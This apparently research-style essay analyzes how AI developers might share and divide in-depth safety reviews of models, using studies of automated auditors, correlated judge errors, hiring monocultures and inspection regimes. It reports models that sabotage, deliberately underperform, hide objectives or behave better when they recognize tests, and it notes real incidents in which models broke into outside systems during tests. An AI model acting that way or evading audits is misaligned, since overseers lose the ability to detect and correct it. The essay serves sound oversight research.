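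They also report a more extreme case, involving a model skeptical of AI regulation. The chat-only agent found the behavior in one of 16 audits, but in 15 of 16 when it could also use a tool that writes the opening words of the model's answers. A second chat-only review of that model would almost certainly have been wasted. Different tools don't always help, however. One tool that alters a model's internal activity to make it more honest led models to admit to problems they didn't have. The agent wasted time on these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

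Other studies suggest that misses cluster. Anthropic built another agent that writes tests for a given behavior, and its tests distinguished models with the behavior from models without it in 88% of runs. The failures were concentrated in a few subtle or rare behaviors. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, audited 163 models they had trained to make biased medical decisions, such as choosing a low dose for Asian patients. An AI auditor examined each model three times and was best at identifying biases about race and worst at identifying biases about age. Without tools for looking inside the model, it did much better on models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning. Any other auditor who relied on that reasoning would have had trouble with the same models.

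The rise from 13% to 42% in Anthropic's hidden-objective test is harder to interpret. Four independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, would include at least one success about 43% of the time, and Anthropic combined "many" agents, presumably more than four. Either the agents tended to miss the same evidence, or the agent that combined their findings overlooked some correct answers.

Evidence can get lost at that stage. In the sabotage exercise, Petri's automated judge almost always flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but the overall report and the average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Thousands of conversations with milder misbehavior obscured the other two models' sabotage. The human auditor found it by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the audit needed a person to succeed. A second automated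 summary would probably have helped much less.

People and AI systems may also have different blind spots. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) used AI models to check the tasks in benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. In one task, the reference solution dropped two data samples that the instructions never mentioned. All five AI models noticed, but the human experts did not. This is a single case about benchmarks, but it suggests that AI reviewers' findings can overlap so much that five reviews are worth closer to one than to five.

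In a recent case outside the laboratory exercises, a second look was valuable because it covered material that the first had left out. In September 2026, Anthropic reported on four incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company first used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that this search had missed, which staff came across while collecting material for METR, the outside evaluator. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found the same four and nothing else as severe.

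Anthropic's audits before release had found no sign of misalignment this severe. Its tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within its permitted scope. Another developer running the same tests would presumably have missed the problem too, however many times it repeated them.

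## Errors in the score that reviewers share

The calculations so far assume that the shared score is correct. An error in the score affects every developer that uses it. Suppose the score ranks 200 models from riskiest to safest, and four developers have ten review slots each. If an unsafe model is wrongly ranked 150th, none of them will review it, whether they all review the same top ten or divide the top 40 without overlap. Working down the list at one review per model, they would need 150 slots to reach it.

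Competition wouldn't lead any developer to review models that far down the list either. A developer that wants credit moves down the list only while the next model looks worth a review slot, and it uses the same score to judge whether it is.

### Random error, blind spots and miscalibration

How much spreading helps depends on why the score is wrong. Suppose ten of the 200 models are unsafe and a review always finds the problem. The numbers in these examples are invented.

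*Random error* changes each time somebody runs the test. A simulated conversation might take a harmless turn, or the judge might misread a transcript. Suppose random error leaves four of the unsafe models in the top ten, four between 11th and 40th place, and two further down. Top-down selection finds four of them, and dividing the top 40 finds eight. Running the test again would give the last two another chance of a high score. Longer tests also help, since averaging over 362 independent conversations reduces random error to about a nineteenth of its size in one conversation.

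A *blind spot* is a kind of problem that the test never brings out, perhaps because none of its scenarios creates the right situation. Suppose seven of the unsafe models are in the top ten and the other three have a problem of this kind, which leaves them at the bottom. Top-down selection and dividing the top 40 both find only the seven, and repeating the same test a thousand times wouldn't change that. If the three models instead scored like typical safe models, each would have about a 17% chance of being in the top 40.

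*Miscalibration* means that the scores are wrong as probabilities, even if they rank the models correctly. Suppose models A and C score 0.8 and 0.4, but their real chances of being unsafe are 0.5 and 0.35. If a review of an unsafe model finds the problem 40% of the time, then according to the scores, a second review of A has 0.192 expected detections and a first review of C has 0.16. With the real chances, these values are 0.12 and 0.14, so the developers should review C before reviewing A again. If every score were too high by the same factor, the best plan for a fixed number of slots would stay the same, but the developers would expect too many detections.

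### Turning a rating into a probability

Petri's ratings aren't probabilities, and Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) cautions that even the tool's average scores are meaningful mainly in comparison with each other. The averages depend on the share of scenarios that could bring out the behavior in question, and that share is largely arbitrary. For example, if deception is scored from 0 to 1, doubling the number of scenarios by adding ones in which no model would deceive a user would halve every model's average.

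Suppose developers calibrate the ratings against their past reviews. They found serious problems in 10 of the 50 models they reviewed with ratings of about 8, and in 2 of the 50 with ratings of about 4. If their reviews catch half of the serious problems and raise no false alarms, about 20 models in the first group and 4 in the second were unsafe. A rating of about 8 then corresponds to a 0.4 probability that a model is unsafe, and a rating of about 4 to a probability of 0.08.

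Dividing the ratings by ten would have given 0.8 and 0.4, making a second review of a model rated 8 and a first review of a model rated 4 look equally valuable. With the calibrated numbers, the second review is worth 0.10 expected detections and the first review 0.04, so the developers should review the model rated 8 again.

Developers who mostly review high-rated models will have few results for calibrating low ratings. A calibration that holds on average can also be wrong for one kind of model, such as models built for coding. Averages have hidden a similar problem in hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied recommendations from pymetrics, a company whose algorithms screen job applicants. Across all positions, the algorithms recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. US regulators start to look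 for discrimination when the ratio falls below 0.8. In about 11% of individual positions, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant.

### Models that recognize the test

Some models behave better when they recognize that they are being tested. Suppose one model misbehaves in 40% of the scenarios it takes to be real and in none of those it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes half of the test scenarios, its measured rate is 20%, so it ranks as safer than a model that misbehaves in 25% of scenarios and never recognizes a test. If the testers can halve the first model's rate of recognition, its measured rate rises to 30% and it correctly ranks as less safe.

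Petri 2.0 includes two measures to make models less likely to recognize that they are being tested. A classifier checks each of the auditor's messages before it is sent and returns it for rewriting if it seems implausible. Anthropic also revised the scenarios by hand, for example by adding concrete background and making opportunities for misbehavior subtler and later in the conversation. The median reduction in how often Claude models said they were being tested was 47.3% with both measures, 37.2% with the classifier alone and 21.7% with the revised scenarios alone.

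These figures count only cases where a model states its suspicion in its reasoning. Anthropic expects unstated suspicion to fall too, but had no concrete evidence of how much. Some clues also can't be removed. A scenario about abuse of power, for instance, has to give the model unusual authority.

Most models misbehaved about as often after the changes as before. If models had often behaved well only because they recognized the tests, more realistic tests should have exposed more misbehavior. Perhaps recognition rarely made the difference, or perhaps the models still recognized many tests without saying so. Several models also took fewer drastic, unrequested actions. Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts and found that some models had simply overlooked opportunities for such actions, which the new scenarios surrounded with routine material. A model can therefore score better on a more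 realistic test without being any safer.

Models also differ in how often they recognize tests. Gemini 3 Pro mentioned being tested more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, but much less often than recent Claude models. A ranking that mixes several companies' models may therefore understate the risk of some more than others, and the models best at spotting tests are the most likely to be too low on the list for review.

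A model could also score well because it was trained on the test. Petri's scenarios are public, so a developer could train a model to behave well in them, either deliberately or by accident if transcripts of the tests end up in its training data. The model might then do well on all 181 scenarios in Petri 2.0 but behave as badly as before elsewhere. Testers could check for this with new, private scenarios. They would need to see whether the model's ratings worsen more than other models' do, because the new scenarios might be harder.

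### Using judges from several providers

For Petri 2.0, Anthropic had three models from different companies (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1) judge every transcript. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine models marked 39 models' answers to exam questions without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after adjustment for accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models marked a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and one of Meta's Llama models as 67% correct, although the Llama model had scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the test and the smaller Qwen model 41%. A safety judge might similarly overlook misbehavior that it is prone to itself, which is a good reason not to rely on just one.

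Adding judges helps less than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 items, the models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. If the models had the same individual error rates but made independent mistakes, their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their mistakes were independent.

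The number of independent judges that a panel of *k* judges is worth is roughly

*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*),

where *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and no number of extra judges with the same correlation could take the panel past about 2.6. If Petri's three judges are correlated to the same degree, they are worth about 1.7.

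Panels can still be useful even when their judges share errors. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports on 21 judges, each combining a model with a prompt, that checked labels for products sold online. The panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges, but it did better than any single judge. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a judge from a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

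More recent models behave similarly. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared AI judges with people on tasks such as grading essays and rating chatbot replies. One judge was Jev, a fast classifier that gives probabilities without explanation. When Jev was most confident and wrong, ordinary language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same companies also repeated the errors.

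Rao and Callison-Burch had graded ratings from several people for six datasets. On five of them, the AI judges agreed with the human labels about as well as one human rater agreed with the others. On the sixth, essays by language learners, agreement was 0.18 for the AI judges and 0.50 for people, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Jev and the language models also gave lower ratings than people on six of the seven datasets with graded ratings. Averaging more judges doesn't remove an error they all make in the same direction, so a panel's ratings need calibrating just as a single judge's do.

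None of these four studies tested judges on safety transcripts, where the judges' errors could be more correlated or less. Judging safety is also harder because a model may be trying to look harmless.

### One shared score or several

Each developer could build its own test and review its own top ten instead of sharing one score. Suppose again that ten of the 200 models are unsafe, that reviews are perfect, and that each test puts four of the unsafe models in its top ten on average.

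| Arrangement | Unsafe models reviewed, on average |
|---|---|
| One score, everyone reviews the top ten | 4 |
| One score, developers divide the top 40 | 8 |
| Four scores with independent errors | 8.7 |
| Four scores that all miss the same two models | 7.5 |
| Four less accurate scores with independent errors | 7.6 |

If the errors are independent, an unsafe model has a 0.6 chance of being left out of each top ten, and so a 0.13 chance of being left out of all four. In the fourth row, two of the unsafe models have a problem that no test reveals, and each of the other eight has a 0.5 chance of being in any given top ten. In the last row, each test puts only three unsafe models in its top ten.

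Giving each developer its own score works far better than having them all review from the top of the same ranked list. If the developers divide that list between them instead, separate scores add little even when their errors are independent, and give worse results if they are less accurate or share a blind spot. Developers who can't agree on how to divide a list would therefore benefit most from having their own tests.

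Research on hiring has mostly compared firms that use separate rankings with firms that share one. Each applicant can take only one job, so firms that share a ranking work down it without overlapping. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, two firms hire one person each, in random order. If both use the shared ranking, the second firm gets that ranking's second choice. If the second firm uses its own ranking, it gets its first choice unless the other firm has already hired that person. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, either ranking's first choice is usually better, on average, than its second.

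A firm that uses a shared ranking slightly more accurate than its own takes a better candidate and leaves a worse choice for the other firm. Both firms can therefore end up worse off when they share the ranking, even though each prefers it to its own.

The loss from sharing a ranking can be small. It was about 4% in one example with three candidates. In another example, with three firms, each firm got 0.551 instead of 0.552. The loss also depends on the kind of error. With 15 candidates and occasional large errors, a firm can do better by using the same ranking as its competitor than by using an equally accurate one of its own.

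The advantage of separate rankings can be much larger when there are many firms. Peng and Garg (2024), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, suppose that each firm's estimate of an applicant is their true value plus a random error. If the firms make separate estimates, an applicant gets a job when the highest one is above a cutoff. With enough firms, the highest estimate overstates nearly every applicant's value by about the same amount. The firms therefore hire almost exactly the best applicants, even if each separate estimate is much less accurate than a shared one would be.

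This depends on large errors being rare enough. If they are common, somebody can get a job because of one large overestimate, and hiring can become close to random. Safety tests that sometimes gave harmless models very high scores would waste review slots in the same way.

Peng and Garg also tested this with real data. Five simulated firms tried to pick people with high incomes from about 13,600 people in Texas, using simple models that each used two facts about a person. In 47 of 50 trials, the firms picked more accurately with five different models than when they all shared any one of the five. With data from California, this happened in only 19 of 50 trials, although the separate models beat the average shared model in 44. That average is a fair comparison for developers who don't know which test is the most accurate.

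A blind spot also undermines Kleinberg and colleagues' guarantee that firms get at least half of the best possible total. The guarantee holds only if every source of advice orders two candidates correctly more often than not, but a test with a blind spot almost always ranks a model with a hidden problem as safer than a harmless one.

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove a weaker guarantee for biased rankings. If the wrong order can be up to 25% more likely than the right one, the best total can be at most about 2.6 times what the firms get, instead of twice. If the wrong order can be twice as likely, the limit is 5 times. With no restriction on the bias, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms. These guarantees compare what the firms get with the best use of the rankings they have. If every ranking underrates the same candidates, the firms could make the best possible use of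 the rankings and still overlook those candidates.

### Whether separate scores would be independent

The pymetrics study shows how similar separate scores can be when they come from one supplier. Applicants play up to 16 short games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to recognize people who play like the client's current employees. It uses the same game results for every position an applicant applies for within 330 days. Bommasani and colleagues obtained about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

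The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average. If each decision had been independent, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would have been rejected from all of them, as would about 0.02% of those who applied to ten. The actual figures were 10% and 4%. This comparison is rough because some positions reject more people than others, but Bommasani and colleagues allowed for that and still found significantly more people rejected everywhere than independence predicts. An earlier experiment sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies, most of which, as far as anyone knows, didn't share a screening system. Rejections in that experiment were close to what independence predicts.

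To see whether the rejected applicants could have succeeded elsewhere, Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run 939 people through 495 of its models. Every person passed at least 52. In a more realistic simulation, where people applied only to positions connected to those they had actually applied for, they needed 25 applications for a 99.9% chance of at least one recommendation, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent. A candidate who fails one version of a supplier's test can thus pass another, but it may take many versions.

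The study doesn't measure how well the rejected applicants would have done the job, so some of the repeated rejections may have been correct. It also contains no causal evidence that sharing a supplier led to those rejections, as co-author Sarah Bana acknowledged in an interview with Smith (2026) in *Q&A*.

Developers who built their own tests would avoid a common supplier, but they would probably still use language models as auditors and judges. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more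 accurate models, even when different companies had made them. Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models.

Kim and colleagues then simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for a job, as ranked by a language model. With 20 firms using different models, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If the rankings had been unrelated, the share would have been about 0.3%. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor match for the job, but the result suggests that a candidate near the bottom of one model's list is often near the bottom of the others.

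The benefit of variety must also outweigh any loss in accuracy. In a related simulation, firms hired the best people when each used one of the newest models, which were more accurate than randomly selected models but also more correlated with each other.

The row of the table in which all four tests miss the same models therefore seems more realistic for AI developers than the row with independent errors. Developers could still gain by publishing their separate scores and dividing up the combined list. Averaging the scores would reduce random error but could hide a useful warning. A model that scores 0.9 on one test and 0.1 on three others averages only 0.3, and the high score might come from the only test that can reveal its problem. Developers would do better to publish every score next to the average and investigate large disagreements.

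### Reviewing some models at random

If every test has the same blind spot, developers can find it only by reviewing models that score well on all of them. In the interview with Smith, Bana advised employers to regularly let a random group of applicants past the algorithm and see how they do. Developers could reserve some review slots for the same purpose.

*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) recommends lotteries for a different reason. They argue that somebody with a slightly weaker claim to a job or a medicine should still have some chance of getting it. That argument doesn't apply to choosing AI models for review, but their calculations show that some kinds of randomness make the allocation only slightly worse.

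One study used Swiss data to predict who would remain unemployed for at least a year, and assumed there was help for a quarter of the people. Half of the places went to those with the highest predicted risk, and a weighted lottery among the next quarter of the people filled the rest. The share of places that went to people who did remain unemployed fell by only 0.8%. In simulations, a lottery that lowered this share by 2% reduced the number of people who got nothing from any of several decision-makers by more than 20%.

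The lottery gives up little because the people in it have similar predictions. It never selects anyone from the lowest 62.5% of the list, so a similar lottery would help developers avoid reviewing the same models near the cutoff, but it would not find models that the shared score wrongly ranks far below it.

Drawing from the bottom loses more expected detections. Suppose the four developers have divided the top 40 models, and they replace the models in 37th to 40th place with one random pick each from the bottom 160. Each dropped model has a 0.1 chance of being unsafe, so if a review finds half of all problems, they give up 0.2 expected detections. If 2% of the bottom models are unsafe, as the score implies, they gain 0.04, for a net loss of 0.16. If a blind spot in the score means that 8% are unsafe, they gain 0.16, and the net loss is only 0.04. They don't need to coordinate their random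 picks, since four picks from 160 models are all different about 96% of the time.

One round of random reviews reveals little. Even if 8% of the bottom models are unsafe, the chance that at least one of the four reviews finds a problem is only 15%. Over ten rounds with similar pools, that chance rises to 80%, but it is still 33% if only 2% are unsafe. A finding would therefore be a reason to suspect the score, but not proof that it is wrong. Forty reviews without a finding wouldn't prove the score right either, because each review misses half of the problems, and about 14% of the bottom models could still be unsafe at the usual 95% confidence level. If the score was right all along, the ten rounds would reduce the expected number of detections by about 1.6.

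A finding from a random slot can be more useful than one from near the top of the list, because it shows the developers what their test is missing. Suppose 8% of the bottom 160 models, or about 13, are unsafe, and all have the same problem. If the developers use the first finding to write a scenario that brings out the problem in half of the others, about six more models would move up everyone's list.

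Developers could also prioritize reviewing low-scored models that are unlike any they have reviewed before. Jain and colleagues tried something similar with people who had few close matches in the Swiss data. They retrained their prediction model several times on different samples, and every version gave a very low risk of long-term unemployment to one person who was in fact out of work for at least a year. Comparing the versions could not have revealed the error, because they all agreed, but a check for unusual cases flagged the person. This is one example the researchers selected, but the same kind of check could point developers to a low-scored model from a new company or one with an unusual training method.

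## Ways to divide the reviews between developers

To avoid reviewing the same models, developers need to know what the others are reviewing or have somebody decide for them. They could show each other how many developers have chosen each model, claim models in turn, assign models by lot or quota, or put their reviewers under one shared body. All four take effort and trust, so developers might first hope that learning from their own results will be enough.

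### Why experience is a poor guide

A hiring firm gets some evidence of competition from its own record, because applicants with several offers turn some of them down. Baek and colleagues calculated how much of this evidence a firm would need. In their calculation, a firm chooses between two groups of applicants. Everyone in a group has the same score and the same number of interviews. The firm interviews the same number of people from each group, counts its hires, and then favors the group with more.

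Suppose a firm's interviews lead to a hire 10% of the time in one group and 15% in the other. To pick the better group with 80% probability, the firm needs 80 interviews in each group, compared with 162 for 90% probability and 254 for 95%. After 80 interviews in each group, it expects 8 hires from one and 12 from the other, but luck typically moves the difference by about four, so the worse group looks at least as good about one time in five. Telling 50% from 70% with 90% probability takes only 24 interviews in each group because the gap is wider.

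Developers who want credit for their findings would face the same problem. If reviews are perfect and only the first developer to report a problem gets credit, each of three developers reviewing a model that scores 0.3 has a 10% chance of credit, while a developer reviewing a model that scores 0.15 alone has a 15% chance. A developer with ten slots per round, five for each kind of model, would need 16 rounds to reach 80 reviews of each kind and 51 rounds to reach 254. If it could see the number of reviewers, it could calculate the 10% chance just by dividing 0.3 by three.

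Developers who review for their own assurance can't learn even this slowly, because a developer's detection rate is the same with ten competitors as with none. An applicant can turn down an offer, but a developer can find a model's flaws however many others are looking.

Published findings would help a little. If four developers carry out 40 reviews of models that score 0.2 on average, and each review finds half of the problems, about four reviews produce a finding. Developers would not know about each other's remaining 36 reviews unless they also published clean results.

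The hiring calculation also assumes that the other firms keep their choices fixed while one firm experiments. If several experiment at once, they make each other's data unreliable. AI developers would also face a changing pool, since many of the models from the first round would be obsolete by the 16th. Baek and colleagues conclude that the platform has to show firms how much competition there is. Otherwise, they expect firms to return to interviewing from the top of the list.

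### The four procedures compared

| Procedure | What developers disclose | Who could abuse it | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing counts | Their plans, to a host that publishes only totals | A developer that enters reviews it won't do | Counts that don't turn into finished reviews |
| Claiming in turn | Which models each of them has claimed | A developer that claims a model to keep others away | Old claims without results |
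| Lot or quota | Conflicts of interest and finished reviews | Whoever controls the list or the draw, and developers that do the minimum | Quick reviews that rarely find anything |
| One shared body | Staff or money, and access to their models | The developers that fund or run it | A backlog, or the same kind of problem missed in many models |

A developer could also judge a rival's model unfairly under any of the first three procedures. A shared body reduces this risk only if its reviewers don't answer to the developers.

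### Showing how many developers have chosen each model

The host of the shared score would need to add a column for planned reviews to its list. Each developer privately enters the models it plans to review, and the host publishes the total number of planned reviews for each model. Developers can then change their plans until a deadline. Afterwards, the host records which reviews each developer has finished.

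Developers should change their plans one at a time. If they all reacted to the same counts at once, they could keep moving together from one group of models to another, as two hiring firms can.

Publishing only totals can still reveal developers' plans. If there are two developers, each can subtract its own entry to work out the other's. Even with four, a single entry next to an obscure model could reveal that one of them is thinking of building a product on it. The host could instead publish only "none", "one" or "two or more". This gives the most important information to a developer that shares credit equally with other finders, since the first competitor halves its credit.

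False entries are a more serious problem. Suppose one developer enters the top ten models and reviews none of them, while the other three avoid them and review the next 30. If the top ten score 0.6 on average, about six unsafe models go unreviewed. Top-down selection would at least have covered those ten. The host can limit the damage by publishing how many planned reviews each developer completed in earlier rounds. Developers would then know whose entries to discount, but only after the first failure.

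Counts also won't reduce overlap among developers who don't mind it. If they review only for private assurance, they will all choose the same models whatever the column shows.

### What job seekers do when they see the competition

Gee (2017), in *The More You Know*, tested this kind of count in an experiment with 2.3 million job seekers on LinkedIn, varying whether they could see the number of applicants for a job. Seeing the number made them 3.5% more likely to finish an application, and the effect was larger for women. This increase alone doesn't show whether people moved to jobs with fewer applicants.

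In *Competition avoidance vs. herding in job search*, Fradkin, Bhole and Horton (2026) ran three experiments on a large online job platform, changing what people could see about each vacancy. Showing the number of earlier applicants increased applications and shifted them toward vacancies that had few. Showing how old a vacancy was also increased applications, especially to new ones.

The shift was modest. *Information About Congestion Redirects Job Search*, which appears to describe an earlier version of this work, reports that the information increased applications to jobs with few or no applicants by 0.9% to 6.4%, depending on the experiment. Hiding a vacancy's age reduced all applications by 1.8% and applications to the least crowded jobs by 4.8%, presumably because people had used age to guess how many others had applied.

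Baek and colleagues cite both lines of work and a 2023 study by Besbes and colleagues, *Signaling Competition in Two-Sided Markets*, as evidence that showing competition can make a market more efficient.

Developers might respond more strongly than job seekers. An extra job application takes little time, but an in-depth review can use up a tenth of a developer's capacity, so a developer has more reason to look at the column before choosing. Developers might also respond in the opposite direction, since a large number of applicants can signal that a vacancy is good as well as that it is crowded, as Fradkin and colleagues point out. Job seekers mostly avoided crowded vacancies, but they compete for a single position, whereas several developers can review the same model. A developer that fears blame for skipping a notorious model might see that three others are reviewing it and decide to review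 it too.

### Claiming models in turn

Taking turns avoids the problem of every developer reacting to the same scores. The developers draw lots for the order, and each claims one model on its turn. The order reverses in the next round, so whoever chose last chooses first. They continue until they have used all their review slots.

The simplest rule would allow only one claim per model, but this can find fewer problems than having no rule. With three developers, two slots each, and the earlier pool of six models, A to F, with scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, exclusive claims give 0.96 expected detections and top-down selection gives 1.10. This assumes that a review finds a real problem 40% of the time and that reviewers' misses are independent.

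Suppose instead that different developers can claim the same model, and that each developer picks whatever adds most to the total. The first claims A and the second claims B. The third also claims A, because a second review of A adds 0.192, while a first review of C adds only 0.16. In the second round, the third developer claims C, the second claims D, and the first adds a second review of B. The total is 1.18, the highest possible. Developers who care only about an equal share of the credit would reach a total of 1.17.

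If reviews catch 90% of problems, exclusive claims are best, with 2.16 expected detections. The rule should therefore depend on what the developers are looking for. They might allow one claim per model when checking for overt misbehavior, and two or three when a model may be hiding something. Baek and colleagues mention a field experiment in which capping the number of applications per job improved efficiency, so this kind of cap has some support beyond the calculations.

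Each claim has to show which developer made it so that others can ask that developer for results. This identification reveals more about a developer's plans than a count does, but it also lets two developers who have claimed the same model agree to use different methods.

The main danger is a *stale claim*, which keeps others away from a model even though nobody is reviewing it. A developer may abandon a review because its staff have to deal with an emergency, or it may never have meant to do the review. For example, a company could claim a model that its own product depends on and then never review it. If developers drop a fifth of 40 claims without telling anyone, they cover only 32 models. If claims expire and developers with spare slots take over the other eight and finish four-fifths of them, the total rises to about 38.

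The expiry date shouldn't be too early. Auditors in the exercise on deliberate underperformance were allowed 48 person-hours per model and still misclassified most of the models. Developers with a tight deadline might mark a model as reviewed after running a few standard tests, and a shallow review can do more harm than a stale claim because it looks like a complete review. The register should therefore show how long each review took and what the reviewers had access to.

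### Assigning models by lot or quota

A lottery can assign the models so that developers don't choose them. Suppose again that four developers have ten slots each. An organizer divides the top 40 models into ten groups of four by rank and randomly assigns each developer one model from each group. If a developer draws its own model, it swaps it for another developer's model from the same group. All 40 models are covered, and no developer has to reveal which ones it would have liked to review.

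The draw also makes it harder for developers to trade lenient reviews. When two companies agree to test each other, each knows who will review its models, so both could go easy in the hope of the same treatment. In a fair draw among four developers, each developer's model is equally likely to go to any of the other three. A developer could still exaggerate the faults of a rival's model that it draws, but this would be riskier if it had to hand over the transcripts so that another developer could reproduce the problem.

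Elon Musk suggested in September 2026 that US and Chinese labs could review each other's models, though some people think fierce competition makes this unlikely (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*).

A lottery doesn't use what developers already know about the models. A company that has run a model for months may have noticed something odd about it, but the draw will probably give that model to someone else. Each developer could instead choose the models for three of its ten reviews. Letting developers trade assignments would also help, but the same two companies could then arrange to review each other again.

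A developer also has little reason to work hard on a model it will never use, and comparing results is a slow way to detect low effort. Suppose a careful developer finds a problem in 10% of its assigned models, while a careless one misses half of the problems and so reports one in only 5%. Applying Baek and colleagues' method to these rates, we would need roughly 110 reviews from each developer to identify the careless one with 90% probability, which is 11 rounds with ten slots each.

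The host could also steer developers without assigning reviews, by showing each developer the models in a different order. Baek and colleagues cite 2025 research by Besbes and colleagues, which found that when supply is limited, a single public ranking has limited value and personalized recommendations can do much better. They also cite a ranking method for a volunteering website that takes crowding into account. Developers would have to trust the host more than they would with an open lottery, because nobody could easily check why a model was near the bottom of a developer's list.

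A quota sets how many reviews each developer must do and can let developers choose the models. If it counts only finished reviews, developers will choose the quickest ones. A better quota would also specify which models must be reviewed and by when. European countries have used such a system for ship inspections since 2011.

### How port inspectors share out ships

Countries inspect foreign ships that call at their ports and can detain the dangerous ones. Under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, signed in 1982, European maritime authorities, later joined by Canada's, coordinate these inspections. Members originally promised to inspect 25% of the foreign ships that visited them each year. They shared their results and tried not to inspect a ship again within six months unless they had a clear reason.

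A new system replaced the 25% rule in January 2011. A common database gives every ship a risk profile based on factors such as its type and age, the record of its flag and operating company, and the faults and detentions that inspectors recorded over the previous three years. High-risk ships are due for inspection about every six months, standard-risk ships about once a year and low-risk ships every two to three years. Inspectors in any port can see when a ship was last inspected and whether the next inspection is optional or due.

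Each country also has a share of the region's inspections, which depends on how many ships call there. EU law lets a country miss up to 5% of its overdue inspections of high-risk ships and 10% of its other overdue inspections, so it is simple to measure whether the country is doing its share of the inspections.

According to the Memorandum's annual reports, inspectors carried out about 24,000 inspections of about 14,800 different ships in 2010, the last year of the old system. In 2011, they carried out about 19,100 inspections of about 15,300 ships, covering about 3% more ships with a fifth fewer inspections. Repeat inspections, meaning any after a ship's first in the same year, fell from about 9,300 to 3,800.

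Not all of these repeats were wasted, since high-risk ships are supposed to get two inspections a year. The new system also lengthened the interval between inspections for ships with good records, replaced the national targets and introduced stricter inspections for some types of ship. Shipping traffic changes from year to year too, so the figures can't show how much of the improvement came from sharing a risk rating.

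The figures also don't show that inspectors caught a greater number of dangerous ships. Detentions fell from 790 to 688, although the share of inspections that ended in a detention rose from about 3.3% to 3.6%. Ships may have become safer, or inspectors may have missed some dangerous ones because they inspected ships less often.

The ship inspection system combines a shared score, a visible record of inspections and a quota, which suggests that developers could also combine procedures. It also allows for errors in the score, since a collision or a report from a harbor pilot can trigger an inspection even if a ship isn't due for one. Similarly, developers could review a model after a credible report of odd behavior, even if its score is low.

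But ship inspectors are public officials with legal powers, and their governments don't usually compete with the ships' owners. The inspectors also follow common procedures and can see a ship's condition for themselves. An AI developer would have to accept a rival's judgment about a problem that may be hard to reproduce.

### When inspectors accept each other's results

Drug regulators in the United States and the European Union spent years on that question of trust. Both inspect factories to check that medicines are made properly, and both used to inspect the same plants. They agreed in 1998 to recognize each other's inspections, but never fully carried out the part about medicines.

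The US and EU tried again with a revised agreement in 2017. Before relying on EU inspections, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assessed each member country's inspectorate separately. It had been observing EU audits of national inspectorates since 2014. It accepted eight countries in November 2017 and the last of the then 28 members in July 2019. Each side can now normally rely on the other's inspection report for a plant in the other's territory, but may still inspect the plant itself if it sees a need.

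A drop in FDA inspections after 2017 wouldn't prove that the agreement had reduced duplication. The US Government Accountability Office found that the FDA's foreign drug inspections fell by about 10% between fiscal years 2016 and 2018, partly because of unfilled inspector posts. The pandemic then halted most foreign inspections in March 2020, eight months after the agreement covered the whole EU. To measure the agreement's effect, somebody would have to count the plants that both sides inspected within a short period and account for these other changes.

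The slow start is more informative for AI developers. Even two experienced regulators with similar rules wanted years of evidence before they skipped their own inspections. Developers have no common standard for an in-depth review, and their reviewers' success rates vary widely. A register of completed reviews will save little work if developers don't trust each other's results.

### Pooling reviewers under one body

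Developers could fund or staff one body that reviews models for all of them, so that they would not need to trust each other. This body would start from the shared score and decide how many reviews each model gets. It could also wait for the result of one review before planning the next, which separate developers can do only if they share results quickly.

Companies might give such a body access that they would refuse a competitor, such as permission to inspect a closed model's internal workings. The body would hold details of unfixed flaws in many companies' models, and so would attract hackers. A single management may also train all its reviewers to work the same way, so that they tend to miss the same problems. The body would need to keep several teams with different methods, even if one method looked best on average.

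A shared body could also handle only the findings. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel summarize a 2025 proposal by 34 researchers for a Disclosure Coordination Center. Anyone who found a flaw would file a standard report describing the system, the flaw and how to reproduce it. If the flaw concerned a model's answers, the report should also include how often it appeared. The center would send the report to everyone who might need to act on it, such as the model's developer and companies that host it.

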